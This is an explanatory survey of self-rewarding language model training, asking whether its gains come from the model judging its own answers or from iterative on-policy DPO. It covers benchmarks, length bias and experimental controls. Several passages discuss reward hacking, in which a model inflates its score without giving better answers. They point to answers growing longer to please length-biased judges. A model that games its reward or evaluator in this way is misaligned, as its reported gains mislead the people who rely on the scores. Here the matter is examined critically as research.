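# Whether self-rewarding gains come from self-judging or from iterative on-policy DPO

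## The self-rewarding loop and the two explanations of its gains

Self-rewarding training improves a language model with feedback the model generates itself. The model writes several answers to each of a few thousand prompts, scores them, and then trains on them so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The new model then repeats these steps. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and found that a model's answers improved over successive rounds without new human labels.

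It is less clear where the improvement comes from. The loop combines self-scoring with a training procedure, iterative direct preference optimization (iterative DPO). Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, had already obtained gains from that procedure using scores from a separate, fixed model. Two years after the self-rewarding method appeared, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, wrote that its core mechanisms "remain unelucidated". Experiments that replace either the self-scoring or the training procedure and keep the other can help, but how much they can show depends on exactly what they replace.

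### Fine-tuning, reward models and judging by prompt

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation is often not an answer. Developers therefore train it to imitate good answers to example prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The next step usually uses human comparisons of answers, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

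In the usual pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), annotators pick the better of two answers and a reward model learns to predict their picks. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

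$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer with a reward higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

The reward model stays frozen throughout. Yuan and colleagues objected that its quality, which depends on the quality of the human comparisons, then limits the whole procedure. They replaced it with LLM-as-a-Judge, in which an ordinary language model receives a prompt containing the user's question, one answer and a marking scheme, and writes a short justification followed by a score. Their scheme awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A self-judge is a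 model that scores its own answers during training. An external judge is a separate, fixed model in the same role, either a reward model or a language model with a judging prompt.

A model can learn to judge from examples. Yuan and colleagues included such examples, the seed judging data, in the fine-tuning that precedes the loop. To make them, they had a fine-tuned model write evaluations of answers that humans had already ranked. They kept only the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking, so the self-judge starts with some information from humans.

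### One round of the loop

A round has four steps. The settings here are those of Yuan and colleagues.

1. The current model writes N = 4 answers to each prompt. Random sampling makes the answers differ.
2. The same model, under the judging prompt, gives each answer a score from 0 to 5. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so it scores each answer three times and the average counts.
3. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. The two form a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the pair drops out. The middle answers go unused.
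4. DPO trains the model on all the pairs. The resulting model returns to step 1.

The training answers are on-policy at the start of each round because the latest version of the model generates them. Even the original run, however, did not depend on the self-judge alone. A separate, fixed chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, a commercial model, compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

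Later work keeps the four steps and varies the settings. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and ran three rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, sampled seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and ran their baseline for four rounds. The papers also number their models differently. Yuan and colleagues' M1 has had only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Zhou and colleagues' M1 has already been through a round of DPO.

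### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

DPO trains on preference pairs directly, without fitting a reward model first. Rafailov and colleagues started from the reinforcement-learning objective above: maximise the reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation, so that $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $q(y)$ the probability that the reference model gives to it. The best model under that objective then gives the answer the probability

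$$p^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)} + \beta \log Z$. The term with $Z$ is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm yields the loss for one pair:

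$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that the model under training and the fixed reference model give to answer $y$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Yuan et al. and Zhou et al. both set it to 0.1. The implicit reward, $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, is positive for answers that training has made more likely than under the reference model and negative for answers it has made less likely.

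Suppose the self-judge gives four answers average scores of 4.33, 3.67, 3.33 and 2.00. The first becomes the chosen answer and the last the rejected one. Suppose also that the reference model assigns them log-probabilities of −120 and −100, so the rejected answer starts out more probable. At the start of the round the model equals its reference, both implicit rewards are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training the log-probabilities are −117 and −107. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7, their difference is 1.0, and the loss has fallen to −log σ(1.0) = 0.31. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to σ(−1.0) = 0.27. The rejected answer is still more probable than the chosen one, which is possible because the loss depends only on changes relative to the reference.

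This calculation doesn't use the scores 4.33 and 2.00. For this prompt, the judge only picks one of the twelve ordered pairs that four answers allow. That choice determines which two answers enter training and which of them training favours. An experiment can change either of these without changing the other.

### Two explanations

The judging explanation attributes the gain to the information in the model's own judgments. On this view, the model can tell better answers from worse ones among its samples, and DPO trains it to write answers more like the better ones. Because the same network writes and judges, its judging also improves as the model does, so each round trains on better labels than the last. Yuan and colleagues, who argued for this view, added no new judging examples after the start. They supposed that a model that gets better at following instructions in general will also get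 better at following the judging instructions. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this can be relied on, since nothing in the loop trains the judging directly. The explanation makes two claims, that the judgments are informative and that they improve, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

The iteration explanation attributes the gains to repeated DPO on fresh samples, with any adequate labeller. "Adequate" has to mean something like ordering two answers correctly clearly more often than chance. Fresh samples help because the pairs then contain answers the current model is likely to give. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, make the same point about a simpler method that trains only on a model's correct answers. Sampling from the current model keeps that method improving late in training, when the model has moved far from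 its fine-tuned starting point. Coin-flip labels give the DPO loss no consistent direction, which is a difficulty for a more radical version of the explanation in which the labels need carry no information.

In both explanations, DPO changes the model and the self-judge supplies the labels. They differ on what would have happened with other labels, so the evidence has to come from experiments that replace part of the loop. Theory has not settled the question. Fu and colleagues proved guarantees for a loop in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer, with no judging prompt. Their analysis counts a round as a failure when the model assigns its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. This criterion measures self-consistency, and a model can meet it with a bad answer.

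### What each control can and cannot show

The most direct experiment is to swap the judge that labels the answers and keep the rest of the loop the same. Zhou and colleagues did this, comparing a self-judge, the implicit reward and an external reward model in otherwise similar loops. If an equally good external judge produces the same gain, self-judging is replaceable, but the labels may still matter, because the external judge's labels were informative too. If a much better external judge produces a larger gain, that shows better labels help, which the judging explanation also predicts.

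It is hard to establish that two judges are "equally good." The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a judge orders as humans do, but two judges with the same accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment with single-round DPO on a small model and human preference data. With clean labels, the trained model's implicit reward agreed with the human preference on 63.3% of pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered that to 62.3%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 57.0%. When the flips depended on answer length, flipping 10% lowered it to 51.7%, barely above chance. A self-judge that favors long answers may therefore do worse than an external judge whose errors are random, even if their accuracies match. Judges can also differ in how often they score two answers equally. Tied pairs are left out of training,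 so a judge that gives many ties leaves the model with less data, and the experimenter has to even out the number of pairs.

The only way to test whether the judge's improvement matters is to freeze the self-judge, so that an early copy of the model scores the answers in every later round. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of chemistry models, calls its frozen judge a "strict control variable", since later gains cannot then come from changes in the judge. If the model still gains as much with a frozen judge, the judge did not need to improve, but its original judgments may still have been essential. If the gains shrink, the reason is less clear, because the updated judge may have been better or the frozen copy may have been less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. It is also not obvious in advance that updating the judge helps. *J-Zero* (2026) argues that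 a fixed judge caps self-improvement, but also that a judge trained on its own labels risks reinforcing its biases.

The random-label control tests whether the labels matter at all by using a coin flip to decide which answer in each pair is the chosen one. Partial noise is not enough for this test. For labels that record how strong a preference is, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) distinguishes flipping 10% or 30% of them, which tests robustness, from flipping 50%, which makes them independent of the truth and so removes the signal. Even with a fair coin, some of the judge's information stays in the loop if the judge first picks its highest- and lowest-scoring answers and the coin only decides which of the two is chosen.

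The remaining parts of the loop can change while the labeller stays the same.

| Part of the loop | Example of a change | If the gain survives | Open even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Answers from an older or a different model | Fresh samples are dispensable | How much the labels contribute |
| Pairing rule | Two answers at random, with the judge deciding the order | Picking the extremes is dispensable | Whether the order within the pair matters |
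| Number of rounds | One round with the same total number of pairs | Repetition is dispensable | Whether the labels or the samples produced the gain |
| Prompts | Another prompt set, the same for every run | The gain does not hinge on one prompt set | Whether another labeller would do as well |

These changes are rarely as clean as the table makes them look. For example, Xu and colleagues restarted each round's training from the fine-tuned model, whereas Yuan and colleagues continued from the latest model, so adding a round makes a different change in each design.

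Wang and colleagues' *Temporal Self-Rewarding* changed the source of answers. In the standard loop, chosen and rejected answers grow more alike. The gap between their scores, with GPT-4o-mini as a neutral scorer, shrank ninefold over the rounds, and Wang and colleagues proved that the DPO gradient fades as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. In their variant, the rejected answer can come from the initial model and the chosen one from a temporary, further-trained model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the variant reached a win rate of 29.44% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 19.69% for the standard loop. The self-judge labelled the answers in both, so the rest of the loop accounts for much of the outcome. However, the comparison does not isolate the source of answers, because the variant's judge also picks from up to 21 candidates per prompt instead of seven. Because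 the gradient fades as answers converge, a plateau in later rounds may only mean that the pairs have become too similar, and is weak evidence that the judge has failed.

### AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and length bias

Most of the reported gains are scores on two benchmarks in which a strong language model judges answers in place of a human. AlpacaEval 2.0, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), has 805 instructions representative of those users typed into a public demo. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. An evaluator, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

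The evaluator likes long answers. Dubois and colleagues gave the baseline model itself an instruction to be concise, and it won 22.9% of the time; with an instruction to be detailed it won 64.3%. To correct for this they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the evaluator's preference from three things:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \phi \cdot \tanh(\Delta \text{length}) + \text{instruction difficulty}\big)$$

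The first term represents the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, $\Delta\text{length}$ is the standardised difference in length between the two answers, $\phi$ is the fitted strength of the length effect, and the hyperbolic tangent makes each further increase in the difference count for less. The third term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. This correction narrows the range for the concise and detailed prompts to 41.9–51.6% and raises the correlation with rankings by human voters on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

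Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the effect of length to the greater amount of information in longer answers. A reader may reasonably want some of that information, so it is also unclear how much of the effect to remove.

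Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, favoring specific, technical problems. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It repeats each comparison with the answers in reverse order, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. Raw Arena-Hard scores also rise with answer length. Llama 3.1 70B went from 44.5 to 53.5 when Li and colleagues told it to give more detail. With their optional correction for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

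Length bias matters particularly for self-rewarding training because the self-judge may share it with the evaluator. If both favour long answers, the loop will teach the model to write longer answers and its benchmark score will rise. Yuan and colleagues reported raw win rates, before the length correction existed, and warned that growing answer length might explain part of their result. Zhou and colleagues reported both raw and length-controlled win rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three rounds of the standard loop, its raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers became 85% longer. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%.

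Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. The starting model alone makes a large difference. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the loop added 12 points of raw win rate to Mistral-7B-Instruct but less than one to a Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned themselves. The evaluator matters too. Dubois and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as evaluator, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large, although the ranking of the models they tested hardly changed.

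Small differences within one paper also call for caution. In *Learning Where It Matters*, three training runs of a preference-training method related to DPO differed only in their random seed, and their raw AlpacaEval win rates had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Zhou and colleagues list two length-controlled scores for their Mistral-7B-Instruct starting model, 23.5% and 22.1%. That gap is about three times the net length-controlled gain from three rounds of self-rewarding.

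## The original experiment with Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, released the results of their experiment in January 2024. They used one pretrained model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and took all their human data from one collection. They claimed that a model's answers and its judgments improve together, in what they call "a kind of virtuous circle", and later work tests this claim.

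### Seed data and training runs

The human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote both sides and rated the results. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 examples from it, using only English, only the first exchange of each conversation, and only the answers that raters had ranked highest. Their SFT baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on these examples alone.

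The seed judging data came from Open Assistant prompts with several human-ranked answers, and the SFT baseline wrote the evaluations. Yuan and colleagues filtered these evaluations against the human rankings. Because many gave a score of 4 out of 5, they also discarded some of the 4s to even out the scores. That left 1,630 examples for training the judge and 541 for testing it.

M1 is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on both sets of examples. It answered about 5,000 new prompts and scored its own answers, which produced 3,964 preference pairs. DPO on these pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then did the same with about 15,000 new prompts, which produced 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those pairs turned M2 into M3. The first round had fewer prompts only because Yuan and colleagues wanted a faster experiment. The share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from about 79% to about 46%. M2's answers may have been harder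 to tell apart than M1's, which would lower the share because tied answers are excluded.

| | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs | none | none | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, raw | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, characters | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
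| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 34.4% | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

### Win rates and answer length

The two rounds of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.44 and then 5.06 points. In the version of the paper published that July, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth model, which reached 22.97%, a gain of only 2.53 points. They expected further rounds to eventually stop bringing improvement.

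GPT-4 also compared answers from pairs of models on 256 other prompts. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its two verdicts disagreed. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. M1 performed about the same as the SFT baseline, winning on 30.5% and losing on 30.9%, so learning to judge did not by itself make the answers better or worse.

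Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract that M3's win rate exceeded those of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That comparison is now less convincing because it uses raw win rates, which longer answers can inflate. M3's answers averaged 2,552 characters. In the leaderboard from Dubois and colleagues' April 2024 paper on length control, that version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 and the benchmark's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049. Their correction for length raised the June GPT-4's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and Claude 2's from 17.2% to 28.2%. They also found that asking the June GPT-4 for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate to 23.2%, above M3's.

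The comparison between M1 and M3 is more important, and it has the same problem. Answers became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds. The leaderboard suggests how length control might have changed the scores. The June GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose answers were about as long as M1's, gained 14 and 11 points from the correction. Two models built on Mistral, whose answers were about as long as M3's, lost 5 and 3.5. If the correction also raised M1's score and lowered M3's, it would remove much of the 10.5-point gap between them, and possibly nearly all of it. The analogy is loose, because the size of the correction depends on how strongly length affects a given model's wins and not just on its average length. But the Mistral model of Zhou and colleagues did gain far more in raw win rate than in length-controlled win rate.

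Yuan and colleagues themselves warned about response length and said its link with estimated quality needed more study, "in our results in particular".

### Human comparisons and academic benchmarks

The best evidence that the answers really improved comes from a small human evaluation. Yuan and colleagues drew 50 of their 256 prompts at random and compared each model's answers with the SFT baseline's. Three of the authors judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided.

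| Compared with the SFT baseline | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| M2 | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| M3 | 66% | 16% | 18% |

M3's record amounts to 33 wins and 9 losses, which is very unlikely to be luck. M1's 14 wins and 23 losses could be luck, although they look worse than the parity GPT-4 found. GPT-4's preferences alone therefore don't explain the trend. Length could still explain part of it, since human judges may also favor longer responses. Dubois and colleagues mention that AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't correct for length because the humans in their data had shown similar biases.

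On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, M3 scored 0.4 points above the SFT baseline. From M1 to M3, scores rose by 0.55 points in writing, roleplay, extraction, science and the humanities, and by 0.34 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where they started much lower. When Yuan and colleagues sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by subject, they found that win rates also rose in most categories, but not in mathematics and logical reasoning.

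Scores fell on seven of the nine academic benchmarks, which have fixed correct answers, from M1 to M2 and again from M2 to M3. The largest fall over both rounds was on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 78.1% to 72.4%. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at about 69.3%, and OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, rose by 0.8 points. The biggest improvement on any of the nine came before the loop started, when the judging examples were added to the fine-tuning data and GSM8K rose by almost ten points, perhaps because those examples contain step-by-step justifications.

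Yuan and colleagues describe these scores as roughly maintained. They note that the training prompts have little to do with such tasks, and that several of the benchmarks measure which multiple-choice option the model assigns the highest probability, whereas the loop trains it to write full answers. They conclude that their training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge better. A self-judge that rewards presentation and often misses errors would produce the same pattern. Training prompts with few reasoning problems would too, and Yuan and colleagues give this explanation for the weaker gains on MT-Bench.

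### How much the judge improved

The virtuous circle requires the judge to improve, which Yuan and colleagues measured on the 541 held-out judging examples. Pairwise accuracy rose from 65.1% for the SFT baseline to 78.7% for M1, then to 80.4% after the first round of the loop and 81.7% after the second. By this measure, training on 1,630 examples filtered through human rankings added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of the loop added 3.0.

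The later gains in accuracy, from 78.7% to 81.7%, are small for a test of this size. Each prompt has 2.85 ranked answers on average. If each of the 541 examples is one answer, the test covers about 190 prompts and somewhat more than 500 pairs, so the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is a little under two points. The differences between models are less noisy than that because all the models were scored on the same test, but the gains would still be more convincing on a larger one.

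By Kendall's τ, another measure in the same table, the judge improved more over the two rounds of training than from the judging data. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that runs from −1, when the judge exactly reverses the human ranking, to 1, when it reproduces it. It rose from 0.233 to 0.253 with the judging data, then to 0.315 and 0.324 over the two rounds. For a judge that never gives two answers the same score, τ is roughly twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so M1's accuracy of 78.7% should correspond to a τ of about 0.57, well above the reported 0.253. Tied scores probably explain the discrepancy, since the result depends on whether a tie counts as an error, as a success or not at all. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a later paper that also trains the judging itself, reports its judges' agreement with a stronger model in two ways, which differ mainly in how they handle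 ties.

A bigger problem with applying either measure to the loop is that the test uses answers written by people, which can differ a lot in content and quality, while in training the judge compares four samples from one model. In one of the resulting preference pairs, printed by Yuan and colleagues, both answers give the same eight tips for taking better smartphone photos, often in the same words. The rejected answer reverses the order of two tips and lacks the chosen answer's closing paragraph. An accuracy of 80% on human-written answers is weak evidence of how often the judge is right about a pair like this, which may not have a right answer at all.

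Accuracy also depended heavily on the judging prompt, so the model's ability to judge cannot be inferred from its ability to answer alone. With the additive five-point scheme, the SFT baseline ordered 65.1% of pairs correctly. With an earlier prompt, which asked the model to choose one of five described quality levels, the same model ordered only 26.6% correctly, and its scores correlated negatively with the human rankings. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the additive scheme, which breaks the judgment into smaller parts.

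Even if the improvement in judging is real, it cannot explain the first 5.44 points of win rate, which are about half of the gain up to M3. M1 labelled all the pairs that produced M2, before the loop had improved the judge. The next round gained slightly less. M2 labelled its pairs with an accuracy 1.7 points higher, but that round also had 75% more pairs and started from a different model, so comparing the two gains does not isolate the effect of better judging.

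### Training without judging data

Yuan and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see how much it contributed. In one, they left out the judging examples and started the loop from the SFT baseline. Without them, the model often did not give its score in the required format, and when it did use the format, the score was usually 4. Most prompts therefore produced no usable pair. The first round had 541 pairs and the second 429, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run.

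| GPT-4's comparison | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| First round with judging data (M2) against SFT baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| First round without judging data against SFT baseline | 46.5% | 18.8% |
| Second round with judging data (M3) against SFT baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% |
| Second round without judging data against SFT baseline | 50.4% | 16.8% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the judging data helps and that the models trained without it lag far behind. That is a fair description of the second round, in which the run without judging data hardly improved further. M3 beat that run's model on 38.7% of prompts and lost on 16.8%. The conclusion fits the first round less well. Training with a judge that was 65.1% accurate and about a seventh as many pairs produced a model that did nearly as well against the baseline as M2 did. M2 beat this model on 34.8% of prompts and lost on 28.5%, which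 is a small difference for a sample of 256 prompts.

The ablation changed both the quality of the judge and the amount of data, so it cannot separate their effects. The wider gap in the second round could reflect better labels or sixteen times as many pairs. Yuan and colleagues could have tested this by training M1 on a random 541 of its own 3,964 pairs. The first round is some evidence against the view that the loop needs an accurate self-judge, but it does not refute it. A judge that gives almost everything a 4 creates a pair only when one answer stands out, so its few labels may have been more reliable than its overall accuracy suggests.

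### Training on high-scoring answers alone

The other ablation kept the self-judge but replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on the seed examples plus 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5 out of 5, with no rejected answers. None of the weights they tried for the new examples helped. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

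The self-judge's approval was therefore not enough to improve the model. How training used the judgments mattered a great deal, which supports the part of the iteration explanation that credits DPO. However, a perfect score is also a weaker signal than the order of two answers. When M1 gave a human-written answer 5 out of 5, humans had ranked that answer first 41.5% of the time. An answer picked at random would rank first about 35% of the time, since prompts had 2.85 answers on average. Many of the 11,254 answers may have been no better than what the model usually wrote, in which case imitating them would change little. DPO needs only a difference between two answers to the same prompt, and it also lowers the probability of the worse one. The experiment does not show which of these advantages was responsible.

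### Outside information

After training on the seed data, the model generated and scored its own answers, but the experiment also relied on other information at several points, including human rankings. Yuan and colleagues used these rankings to filter both the instruction examples and the judging examples. They also used the held-out human rankings to compare judging prompts, so the self-judge's measured accuracy on those same rankings may be slightly too high.

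The fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts but no answers or scores. Meta had tuned it on more than a million human annotations. For each new prompt, its input included eight examples, six from the human-written seed data and two it had generated earlier, and automatic filters then removed near-duplicates. The trained models could probably have written the prompts too. In a test with 30 sets of examples, M1, M2 and M3 produced new prompts every time, though M2 and M3 tended to start answering them. Yuan and colleagues did not train on those prompts.

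Claude 2 affected the result more directly, by helping decide when to stop training. During DPO, Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. With 16 pairs per step, 200 steps cover 3,200 pairs, most of the first round's data, so Claude 2 probably had few checkpoints to choose from. Its choice added very little information compared with thousands of labels. But the comparisons used the AlpacaEval prompt, which favours checkpoints that do well on that kind of test. Stopping on an external judge's advice can also end a round before the self-judge's errors do visible damage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the loop would behave if the model had to decide when to stop.

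### The missing controls

None of the runs changed the judge while keeping the rest of the loop the same. The obvious way to do this would have been to label M1's answers with a reward model trained on the same Open Assistant rankings. Xu and colleagues' earlier runs with a fixed reward model did not use this model and data. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that the improving self-judge is "a clear advantage over having a separate reward model". They argue that a separate reward model cannot improve without new human preference data. That may be true, but it does not follow that the judge's improvement caused any of the gain in win rate.

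One more training run with a frozen self-judge, in which M1 instead of M2 labelled M2's answers, would have tested whether updating the judge contributed to the gains. A random-label control would have been equally simple, with the preferred answer chosen at random in each of the 3,964 first-round pairs. Without this control, the experiment does not directly measure how much the labels mattered.

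Yuan and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They had tried only one setting, and they did not know whether reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers, could occur in their loop. They added that a language model both supplied the training reward and did much of the final evaluation, and thought this called for deeper analysis than they had provided. The growth in answer length is the obvious candidate for reward hacking. A run with different labels could also have shown whether the answers grew longer because the self-judge preferred long ones or because repeated DPO lengthens answers under any judge.

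## Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model

The self-rewarding loop's training procedure comes from Xu and colleagues, who used a fixed reward model instead of a self-judge. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, one round of DPO gave a win rate of 50.2%. A second round raised it to 53.6%, averaged over three random seeds.

So the loop can improve a model without a self-judge, but it is unclear what produced the 3.4-point gain. The second round used both answers from a better model and 20,000 new prompts. Each round restarted from the fine-tuned model, so the second model did not simply build on the first one's training.

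*RLHF Workflow* gives an open recipe for a similar loop in which a separate preference model is the labeller. According to the paper, such training is widely reported to do much better than offline training, in which the model trains on answers collected beforehand. Several later experiments help explain this advantage by keeping the labeller fixed and varying the answers.

### What changes from one round to the next

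An extra round of iterative DPO usually changes three things at once. The model trains on answers sampled from its latest version, that version becomes the reference model in the DPO loss, and the model gets more training, often on new prompts. Any of these changes could raise the model's score, regardless of where the preference labels come from.

Updating the reference model lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed reward $r(y)$, and that each round reaches the optimum of its loss. The first round then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, up to a constant. If the result becomes the new reference model, the next round applies the same factor again, and after $K$ rounds

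$$p_K(y) \propto q(y)\, e^{K r(y)/\beta},$$

where $q$ is the original reference model. A single round with the weaker penalty $\beta/K$ would give the same result. For example, take two answers that start out equally probable, with rewards that differ by 0.1, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The better answer is 2.7 times as probable as the other after one round and 20 times as probable after three.

If the reference model stays at $q$, every round has the same optimum, and further rounds can only bring the model closer to it. The source of the answers doesn't affect the optimum either, as long as the pairs cover every possible answer. Real training sets cover very few of them, so fresh answers can still change the result.

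### Fresh answers under a fixed labeller

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this with small T5 models and a fixed reference model. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two answers' log-ratios towards a fixed target. In place of human judges, they used an 11-billion-parameter model to label an existing set of answer pairs. The offline runs trained directly on those pairs. For the online runs, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to label new pairs sampled from the current model at every step. The online runs therefore had no extra information about the large model's preferences.

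Tang and colleagues compared online and offline runs that had moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, and the online runs generally had higher win rates. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two of them.

As a control, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained new models on the result. The prompts, answers and labels were the same, but the models no longer trained on answers at the time they were likely to give them. Overall, the new models did little better than models trained on the original offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset, where they came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers can be slightly out of date.

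The effect may be weaker in other settings. On two of the three datasets that Tang and colleagues tested with several model sizes, the gap between online and shuffled data shrank as the models grew to 11 billion parameters. With a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the winning answer, shuffled data worked about as well as online data.

Generating new answers during training also made a large difference for a newer model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that writes the answers to match the model in training. One open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, labelled the answers to chat prompts in every run, and a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems. In the offline runs, all the answers came from the starting model.

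| Refresh of the answering model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as evaluator | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3% | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | not reported | not reported | not reported | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7% |

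The offline run nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, and refreshing the answers added about 30 points more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive alternative to repeated sampling, in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy answers before training and mixes it with existing data. The offline run suggests that a single batch can provide about half the gain on AlpacaEval. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step.

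These runs isolate the effect of fresh answers less well than the shuffling experiment does, because in some of them Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the answering model. The size of the advantage also depends on the evaluator. With GPT-4o judging Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 steps added only about 5 points to the offline result. Still, DPO with a good external labeller and no self-judge gained more than 50 points on AlpacaEval.

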